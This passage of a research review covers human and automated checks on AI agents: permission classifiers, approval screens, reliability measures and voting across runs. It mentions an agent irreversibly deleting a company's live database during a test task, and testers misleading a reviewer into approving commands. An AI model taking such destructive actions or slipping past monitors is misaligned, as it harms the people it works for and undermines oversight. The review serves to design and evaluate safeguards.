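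These figures do not show which reviewer is better, because each company used its own cases, and invented cases can be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI's measure of harmless actions also assumes that people were right to approve the requests.

The companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer should see. Codex's reviewer can read tool results and occasionally looks things up itself, so it could check whether job abc123 belongs to the user. But it also reads the agent's own account of events, which Anthropic removed from its own reviewer's input because it lowered accuracy. No published test compares the two designs on the same actions.

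If Auto-review refuses an action the user wants, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then receives the approval, but can still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### Asking a model narrower questions

A reviewer that must judge a whole action at once can be misled by a plausible request. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) describes JevAct, a gate that breaks the judgement into small questions. JevAct is meant for agents that work under a written policy, as in customer service.

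Before the agent starts work, a strong model reads the company's policy. For each tool that changes records, it writes a list of yes-or-no questions and a logical rule for combining the answers. For a cancellation, one question is whether the user asked to cancel, rather than only asking about cancelling. The model also writes a short program that calculates facts such as the hours since the booking. The gate then checks each proposed change, called a write, as follows.

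1. The program reads the records and lists any definite violation of the policy.
2. A small "decision model" called Kev answers the questions. It produces no text, only a probability for each possible answer. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.
3. If the program has found a violation, or the answers fail the rule, the gate discards the write and tells the agent what was wrong. Otherwise the write goes ahead.

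The gate also checks hand-offs, when the agent passes the customer to a person or says that nothing more can be done. Kev identifies the customer's problem and which of the required troubleshooting steps remain open. A step stays open if nobody has discussed it. For instance, if the agent never asked whether the customer was travelling, it hasn't ruled out a roaming problem.

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, and counted how many tasks an agent solved in all three attempts. On 114 telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the newer Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. On 50 airline tasks, four of six agents improved and two got worse. The researchers switched off the hand-off check for the airline tasks because it had flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations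 that ended well.

Much of the airline improvement came from ordinary code. In a single run of each version with GPT-4.1, the agent solved 50% of tasks without a gate, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the program alone and 72% with both. It still solved 50% when it was told to reconsider every write and none were checked. But for another agent, reconsidering helped as much as the full gate, so some of the benefit may come from a second attempt rather than the reviewer's judgement.

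The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. The share of tasks solved every time fell by 1.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 7.9 to a rise of 4.4. Real customers differ from both simulations, so the size of any benefit in real use is uncertain.

The gate also misses most wrong writes. The researchers labelled 260 airline writes and found 101 wrong. Kev's answers caught 32 of these and wrongly flagged two of the 159 correct writes. Forty-two of the wrong writes failed none of the questions, because the questions cover the company's policy but not everything the customer asked for. The gate is tuned to interrupt rarely, which suits bookings that staff can reinstate.

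The gate's handling of disagreement also suits reversible work better. The agent may revise a flagged write twice, and after the second objection the gate tells it to answer the user instead. If the agent proposes another write anyway, the gate lets it through unchecked so that the conversation can't stall. For an irreversible action, stopping to ask a person would be safer.

### What the companies say about relying on their reviewers

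Neither company claims that its reviewer makes an agent safe. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to the documentation, auto mode reduces prompts "but does not guarantee safety", and users should keep it for tasks whose general direction they trust. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code fails closed.

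OpenAI says that Auto-review can make mistakes, especially in unusual situations, and should supplement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They do not expect any system of this type to offer firm guarantees, and they warn that the reviewer is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

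### What an approval request should show

If people must still approve the most serious actions, each request has to give them enough information to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products in use show the raw command on a single line, the least informative format it considers. At PocketOS, such a prompt would have shown a web request containing a volume's identification number. Crane could have approved it without realising that the volume held his customers' reservations.

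A request for that deletion could have given the facts below.

| What the person needs to know | For the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| The target, by a name they recognise | The storage volume that holds the live database |
| The scope of the effect | All reservations, payments and customer records, and the volume's backups |
| Whether they can undo it | Not from the dashboard; the newest separate copy is three months old |
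| What they originally asked for | A routine task in the test environment |

Products rarely show the third fact, whether the user could recover from the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts include it, so that deleting data with a backup doesn't look as risky as deleting data without one. The fourth fact lets the person see when an action doesn't match the task.

The software should look up these facts itself, because an agent that has made a mistake will repeat it in the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) take the tool, file and recipient from a record that the agent can't write to. They also recommend a second check if any of these changes after the person approves.

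Some dangers aren't visible in the action itself. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send that. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the person approving it knows how the file was made. Their approval screen shows the user's restriction as a quote, the exact transfer, and one sentence on what the file contains and where it will go, linked to the supporting events.

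They compared four screens, each with 20 volunteers who decided on six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
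| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance, although decisions were somewhat faster with the organised one. The organised screen did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests on each screen.

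Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. These volunteers were probably more suspicious than someone at work would be, because half of the requests they saw in 20 minutes were unsafe. A good request makes approval more useful, but an irreversible action still needs a delay or a backup.

### One plan or a hundred commands

The best screen took people 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, a hundred commands would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep reading carefully for that long. Alternatively, the person could approve the agent's plan before the agent begins. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, plans are among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve.

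A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the goal in the user's own terms. A person who wanted old accounts archived will notice the word "delete" in a ten-line plan, but may miss it in the sixtieth command. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started. Either reason could explain why Claude Code's users reject plans thirteen times as often as commands. That difference doesn't prove that people catch more danger by reviewing plans, because users often send a plan back when they want a different design. Nobody has repeated the 1,053-person test with the dangerous step in a plan.

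Approving a plan also doesn't mean approving every action the agent takes. The plan may say "remove inactive accounts" without listing them, and the agent may depart from the plan when something fails. The PocketOS deletion was a reaction to an unexpected login problem, so a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned the deletion. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the classifier reviews the commands that follow.

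Approving a plan therefore works best with a second request just before any irreversible step, once the software can list the exact accounts or files. These requests can be rare. In OpenAI's sample, three of 10,000 actions reached the user, so a person would have time to read each request properly.

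## How is unstable behaviour measured?

To reserve human attention for an agent's riskiest steps, an operator first has to find out which tasks the agent handles unreliably. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, researchers run a task several times and compare the results, actions and costs.

### Wrong every time, or only sometimes

Suppose the correct refund for an order is €100. One agent misreads the policy and refunds €80 in every run. A second agent refunds the correct amount in six of eight runs, but €60 in one run and €140 in another. A single test exposes the first agent's error, which a clearer instruction or a fixed rule may then correct, but the second agent passes a single test three times out of four.

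Statisticians describe this difference with two quantities. Bias is the gap between an agent's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers spread around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the correct answer, the two add up:

error = bias² + variance

The agent that always refunds €80 has a bias of €20 and no variance, so its error is 20² = 400. The erratic agent's refunds average €100, so it has no bias, but its variance is (40² + 40²) ÷ 8 = 400. The two agents have the same total error but need different remedies.

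*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applied this split to language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, generally using at least 30 attempts at each science question or coding task. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the agent that always refunds €80 and 1 for the erratic one.

The share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long attempts might reflect harder tasks, so the researchers also split the attempts at each task into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were more scattered in the longer half, although average scores were similar. With o4-mini, averaging several answers to a question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts this way, because it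 can't reset the world between them.

The paper drew criticism on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that variance can make up a very large share of a model's error even if the model hardly ever errs, since the measure ignores the size of the error. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for how consistent a model's errors are across attempts. Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, accepts that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors but questions the cause, since for any model, some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long one can. Operators can still treat long tasks as less predictable without knowing the cause.

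*ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems, reports a small experiment that fits this pattern. The researchers ran six scenarios five times each. Scenarios that needed one to three steps ended the same way every time, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. Runs that reached a verdict always agreed with each other. The variation came from runs that stopped with an error, which is a milder problem than reaching opposite verdicts.

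### The chance that every run succeeds

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the same agent is almost 100%. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best attempt and discard the others, while pass^k suits work where every run has consequences for the user, such as sending a payment.

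An agent's average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. Suppose two agents both average 90% on ten tasks. One always solves nine of them and always fails the tenth, so it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. The other has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so on average it succeeds eight times in a row on only about 43% of them. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the task it fails, but the second could fail on any of the ten.

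To estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, researchers calculate the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overstates reliability on average when there are few runs.

The share of tasks an agent solves at least once can be much larger than the share it solves on every attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to operate a desktop computer. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, and about 36% in all ten.

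### Consistency of outcomes, actions and cost

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of consistency that does not simply reward agents for being more capable. They run each of T tasks several times and record the success rate p for each task. Outcome consistency is then

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The variance of a result that is either success or failure is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting that from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task can score as follows.

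| Successful runs out of five | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

A single failure in five runs lowers the score by almost two thirds. An agent that fails every time scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside the success rate. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests agents on rebuilding electronic circuits, includes two models whose paired attempts had similar scores only because both attempts scored near zero. Scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable, because an agent with an exactly even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

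Rabanser and colleagues compare the steps an agent takes in each pair of runs in two ways. The first compares the mix of action types. The second counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose an agent cancels a booking by finding the customer, reading the booking, cancelling it and sending an email, but in the next run it reads the booking before finding the customer. The mix is identical and scores 1. Two of the four steps differ, so the order scores 0.5.

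Consistency of cost is calculated from the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or number of calls, divided by its average. The score is e raised to minus the average of these ratios. If runs cost €2 on average with a standard deviation of €1, and money is the only resource counted, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on every task. The tasks came from τ-bench's airline set and from GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

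- Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.
- Agents repeated the same kinds of action more faithfully than the same order.
- Costs varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task.

GPT-5.5, one of the stronger models, solved 79.5% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its consistency scores were 0.83 for outcomes, 0.88 for the mix of actions, 0.82 for their order and 0.84 for resources. It was less consistent on GAIA, with an overall score of 0.61 on Princeton's *Agent* page for the same model.

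Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with one kind of agent software. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero wherever they could. Even at zero, small differences in how servers process requests can change the output. Agents in ordinary use often run at higher temperatures, so they may be less consistent than these results suggest.

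### Results that change when the task is repeated

An agent's average success rate can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two runs of an ordinary agent on the same 100 tasks at temperature zero. The success rate moved from 88% to 91%, but 15 tasks changed outcome: six went from success to failure and nine from failure to success. The average success rate of GPT-5.4 in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) was also steady, varying by about one percentage point across three full repeats. An operator can learn little from a steady average about whether a particular customer's request will go well.

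In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had each agent do 50 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark five times each. They graded each run as a pass, a partial pass or a fail and counted the tasks whose grade changed between runs. They excluded runs that failed because of faults in the testing equipment.

| Model | Tasks whose grade changed |
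|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (later test) | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (later test) | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 (later test) | 40% |

With 50 tasks, each figure could be off by ten points or more. Measured instability can also differ between sets of runs. The researchers compared the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a separate set of five runs on 87 tasks, which included these 50. In that set, only 25% of tasks changed grade. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 should have changed, but 23 did.

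On the 87-task set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them in all five runs, so a single pass can mislead. About 22% of the variation in its scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks, so an operator who can identify them can add gates there.

Stronger models' results also varied between runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks done by typing commands. Using five runs per task from a public leaderboard, Sediqin and colleagues found that between 27% and 42% of tasks changed from pass to fail or back, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its earliest run but failed 21 of those at least once in the four later runs. The submitters chose their own software and settings, so these figures don't measure the models alone.

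### Randomness, vague instructions and changing plans

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes of instability on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. Random sampling explained only part of the instability. When they removed it from three smaller open models, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. None became fully consistent. Giving these models the same plan for each run didn't reliably help either.

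They tried other changes with stronger models.

| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, after a further revision of the plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

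Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 most. The researchers wrote them using the benchmark's own grading scripts, so the agents knew exactly what counted as success. Real users often don't know this in advance, so the gain from ordinary clarification may be smaller. Letting agents retry with specific feedback helped more than telling them only that they had failed. With up to five retries, Kimi 2.5 solved 63.4% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 49.6% without specific feedback. Retrying only works where a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

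Some instability remained even with clear instructions, because the agents chose different strategies in different runs. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 but made Claude less reliable at first. The researchers suspect Claude's tendency to write code produced changes that their feedback system couldn't detect. They also told the system which earlier runs had succeeded, information an operator would have to get another way.

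### Runs that drift

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studies how a model fails at a task that it can solve on another attempt. It uses records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times. The model succeeded in some runs and failed in others for 22.5% of model-task pairs, failed every run for 65.0%, and succeeded in every run for 12.5%.

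For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one he was judging. He then scored each run by how closely its tools matched the list. If the list is search, read, edit and send, and a run uses search, read, send and delete, they share three of five distinct tools, so the run scores 0.6.

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance during the first half of a run, slight at three quarters, and clear by the end. An unusual tool call also raised the probability that the next call would be unusual by about 23 percentage points, from a base of roughly 18%. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually from a workable path instead of making one decisive wrong turn near the start.

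Lee calls the effect causal because the model and the task are the same within each comparison. That rules out differences in ability or difficulty, but an agent may try unusual tools because it is already failing. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome, and proposes an experiment to test this.

He also estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this monitor. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. In live use, the three-quarter point of a run would be unknown, and a restart would help only if it could undo the earlier actions.

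### What can be measured before an action

Some measures require many earlier runs, and others are available while the agent works.

| Measure | What it needs | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Pass^k and outcome consistency | Many finished runs of similar tasks, with a way to grade them | Before the agent starts |
| Match with the usual tools | Several successful runs of the same task | During the run |
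| Predicted disagreement between runs | A predictor trained on earlier runs | At each turn |
| The agent's own confidence | A question to the agent | At the end of the task |
| Differences between several proposals for one call | Several proposals, none of which runs | Just before the call |

Five successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would do this about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in less than 5% of runs, an operator would need 59 runs without a failure. If a failure could destroy something, the operator would have to do these runs on a copy. The result would apply only to tasks like those tested.

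In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate, at each turn, how much two future runs from the same point would contradict each other. In tests with Qwen models, using it reduced one measure of variation in seven of eight settings and improved task progress in all eight. The tests do not show whether a high estimate predicts a harmful action.

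Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 rated its successful runs higher than its failed ones in about 72% of comparisons. A rating given after the task would come too late if an email had already gone out, but software that stages the email could use the rating before sending it. At 72%, the rating could prompt an extra check but couldn't replace one.

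A different route is often harmless, so a gate that blocked every unusual route would stop a lot of sound work. For example, a programmer who asks for input checks on a login form may not care whether the agent writes the tests before or after the code. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving route consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is useful. Lee's list of usual tools is also less informative when a task has several good solutions, because few tools appear in most of the successful runs.

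Two runs can also call the same tools in the same order and do different things. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements of six models on 19 tasks, in which similarity across runs was about 0.87 for tool order but only about 0.69 for tool inputs. Differences in the inputs did not predict whether the task succeeded, and many were presumably harmless, such as a reworded search. But an agent that looks up a customer, reads the record and deletes account 4417 in one run and account 4471 in the next still gets a perfect score for tool order. Before an irreversible call, it is more useful to compare the target, amount and recipient across several proposed calls, and to hold the call back if they differ.

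## Does comparing several candidate plans make the final action safer?

An operator with several proposals for the same action can vote or filter. Voting means carrying out the most common proposal. Filtering means acting only if the proposals agree, and otherwise stopping or asking a person. Suppose an agent calculates a refund three times and gets €80, €80 and €100. With voting, the customer receives €80, but with filtering, the customer receives nothing until someone has looked at the order.

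Voting was first used to improve single answers. In a method called self-consistency, a model answers the same question many times, with enough randomness for its reasoning to vary, and software keeps the most common answer. Mehta (2026) reports in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that this raised accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions by 5 to 17 percentage points. Mehta then tested whether agents, which take many steps and use tools, benefit as much.

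### Voting and filtering in 8,000 runs

Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each. The questions required facts from more than one document, and the agent had tools to search for titles, fetch a text and submit the answer. The agreement score for a question is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten score 0.7. A filter accepts the answer if the score reaches a threshold the operator chooses.

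Agents that behaved consistently were right more often. Models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they used at most two different sequences of actions across ten runs, but only 41% to 65% when they used four or more. Question difficulty explains part of this gap. After Mehta adjusted for it, the link held for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The next table shows what an operator could gain from three runs per question.

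| Model | One run | Vote of three | When all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised scores by zero to two points. Even with ten runs, it added only 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, and it lowered Gemini's score by 0.4. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, which commit the agent to a wrong path. Several runs often take the same wrong path.

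Filtering raised accuracy on answered questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the models and by about one point for Gemini, but it reduced coverage, the share of tasks on which the agent acts. With one run, Claude answered 81.5% of all questions correctly and 18.5% incorrectly. With the filter, it answered 54% correctly and about 7.5% incorrectly, leaving the remaining 38% for someone else to handle.

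A stricter filter gives up more coverage for more accuracy. Requiring five matching runs raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2%, with coverage of 48.1%.

### Errors that more runs can't remove

On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took nearly the same path every time and its most common answer was wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which helps explain why Llama gained most from voting. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of these answers were marked wrong only because their form differed from the official one, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

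A hypothetical agent shows how shared errors limit both methods. On 60% of its tasks, the agent is right every time. On 8% it is wrong every time, and on the other 32% it is right half the time. Whenever it gets a particular task wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Wrong with one run | Wrong with a vote of three | Acted on if all three agree | Acted on and wrong |
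|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Always wrong | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Right half the time | 32% | 16% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| All tasks | 100% | 24% | 24% | 76% | 12% |

On a task that the agent gets right half the time, all three runs are right one time in eight and all three are wrong one time in eight. The filter acts only in those cases, so it acts on a quarter of these tasks, and half of those actions are wrong. Overall, the vote errs as often as a single run. The filter acts on 76 of every 100 tasks and gets 12 of those wrong, an error rate of about 16%.

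Majority voting would help if the agent were right more than half the time on the uncertain tasks. If each run is right 70% of the time, a vote of three is right 78% of the time. At 30% per run, the vote is right only 22% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Requiring more runs to agree before the agent acts helps a little. If ten runs had to agree, the agent would act on about 68% of tasks and err on nearly 12% of those. Adding more runs wouldn't lower that error rate, because the runs also agree on the tasks the agent always gets wrong.

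Some designs assume that runs err independently, including the system in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which votes on each small step using runs with different random seeds. If that were true, an agent that errs on 8% of steps would err on 1.8% after a vote of three. Voting would not lower the error rate at all if every run erred on the same 8% of steps.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 sampled answers and found that high agreement did not reliably mean an answer was correct. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed for 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those. GPT-4.1 is old and these questions were too hard for it, so the result doesn't indicate how often current models would be wrong on routine work. It does show that a model can repeat an answer it has no good grounds for.

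Disagreement between runs was still a better warning sign than the agent's stated confidence. Mehta measured how often each sign would correctly tell a failed question from a successful one, where guessing gets 50%. For the three models in this comparison, disagreement scored 65% to 74% and stated confidence 48% to 55%. Using both did no better than disagreement alone. Newer models may judge themselves more accurately, as GPT-5.5 did on airline tasks in tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

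### From questions to deletions and payments

Mehta's agents only read documents, so no run could change what the next one found, and a wrong answer did no damage. If an agent ran the task of deleting a company's inactive accounts three times, the later runs would start from records that the first had already changed. Their agreement would then mean little, and the accounts would be gone before anyone compared the runs.

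The results are also too weak to justify an irreversible action by themselves. When all three runs agreed, the better models were still wrong on about one question in eight. A filter reduces the number of wrong payments or deletions that reach the commit but does not stop all of them, so the operator still needs a delay or a backup.

Mehta also ran the models on tasks that change something, with five attempts at each of 50 software bugs. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as before. But Mehta had success rates for only ten of the bugs, so this doesn't show that filtering would have improved the results. Disagreement is probably a good reason to stop before a deletion too, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

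### Comparing effects instead of wording

Plans with the same wording can have different effects. Two plans may both be worded "delete accounts with no orders in the past year", but if one counts cancelled orders and the other doesn't, they delete different accounts. Plans with quite different steps may also delete the same 300 accounts. An operator can compare the plans' effects before running any of them on live data.

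1. The software gives each candidate its own staged copy of the records, so that no candidate sees another's changes.
2. Each candidate carries out its plan on its copy. Emails and payments wait in a queue.
3. Ordinary code lists what each candidate changed: the records deleted or altered, the amounts and the recipients. It ignores harmless differences, such as timestamps or the order of the steps.
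4. If the lists match, the software passes one of the results to the remaining checks and commits that same result. If they differ, it stops and shows a person the difference.

The difference between the plans is useful in itself because a person can't easily check a list of 300 accounts but can look up the eleven that appear on only one list.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that runs on separate virtual machines can still interfere with each other through a shared email account, cloud folder or shopping cart. For actions that affect these shared resources, the software would have to hold the calls unsent and compare their contents.

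### Picking the best of ten finished runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide the closest evidence that comparing effects works. Their agent attempted each of 361 desktop tasks ten times from the same starting state. For every action, a model compared the screen before and after and described what had changed. A second model then compared all ten lists of changes at once and picked one run.

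With GPT-5, this raised the success rate from 62.6% for a single run to 69.9%. Five runs each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%. The researchers also varied what the judging model saw, using ten runs by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, whose single-run success rate was 49.8%.

| What the judge compared | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A short summary of each run | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
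| What each action changed | 60.2% |

A judge that scored each run separately, instead of comparing them, reached only 50.4%, hardly better than a single run.

On the 159 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful run 78.4% of the time by the benchmark's scoring. The researchers checked the other choices by hand, found that many were valid solutions the benchmark didn't recognise, and put the figure at 92.8%. Most of the remaining mistakes came from errors in the lists of changes. In one, the model that wrote the list missed a minus sign. An operator checking payments should have code read the amounts from the data instead of a model reading them off a screen.

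This method always picks one of the ten runs, even if all of them are wrong. With one run from each of four models, at least one run succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, so on the other 19.5% the judge could only choose among failures. Before an irreversible action, the judge would need the option to reject every run.

### Picking one action at each step

Full runs need a copy of the whole environment, which an agent working directly on a user's computer usually lacks. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation and describes a method that generates four or eight candidate actions at each step, has a stronger model pick one, and runs only that one.

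On 89 command-line tasks, the success rate of a large open model, K2-Horizon, rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. The success rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.6, rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. Both agents needed 40% to 50% fewer steps.

There is only slight evidence that the agents also acted more safely with selection. Another model checked a sample of runs on 36 of the harder tasks for bad behaviour. It flagged risky actions in 10% of Qwen's ordinary runs and 3% of its runs with selection. For K2-Horizon, the rate rose from 3% to 4%. Neither change was statistically reliable.

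This may be because the selecting model was instructed to pick the action most likely to make progress on the task. It tended to pick edits over actions that only inspected files, and long commands that chained several operations together. Both habits save steps, but long chained commands are harder for a gate or a person to check, and looking before acting prevents many honest mistakes. An operator who wants safer choices would have to ask for them, for example by instructing the model to favor actions that can be undone.

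Simple voting on each step gives modest gains that soon level off. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), taking the most common of ten proposed actions raised a web agent's success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%. Going from ten proposals to twenty doubled the computation and lowered the rate by 0.2 points.

### Combining agreement with confidence

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score candidates by agreement and confidence together. Their agent attaches to each proposed action a confidence between 0 and 1 and a sentence about its doubts. If the confidence is below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 0.95, the software holds the action back and has the agent reconsider it three times in parallel, with those doubts in the prompt. Each distinct action then gets a score:

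score = sum of the confidences of the candidates that propose it ÷ number of candidates

Suppose two candidate plans refund €80, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and a third refunds €100, with a confidence of 0.95. Adding the confidences for each amount and dividing by the three candidates gives €80 a score of 0.50 and €100 a score of 0.32. The software therefore chooses €80, even though the €100 plan has the highest individual confidence.

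They tested this on 140 simulated household tasks and 140 simulated shopping tasks.

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Vote of six at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Agreement and confidence combined | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Voting did better here than in Mehta's study, possibly because a vote on each action can stop a bad step before later steps build on it, whereas Mehta's study applied voting to final answers.

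Reconsidering can also cause failures. Compared with the ordinary agent, the combined method turned 14.3% of tasks from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure. In one of the newly failed tasks, the agent correctly recognised a pen, then doubted its answer, went to search a drawer and ran out of steps. The agent's confidence often rose more during reconsideration when tasks failed than when they succeeded, in some cases from about 0.5 to 0.9. A gate shouldn't allow an irreversible action just because the agent's confidence rose after reconsideration.

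The method always ends by carrying out the top candidate, even if its score is low. Before that, if the best score stays low, the software can show an agent with a shortened history its full history and let it reconsider once more. An operator could protect payments by using the same score to refuse any action below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that, though they suggest more caution for actions that spend money.

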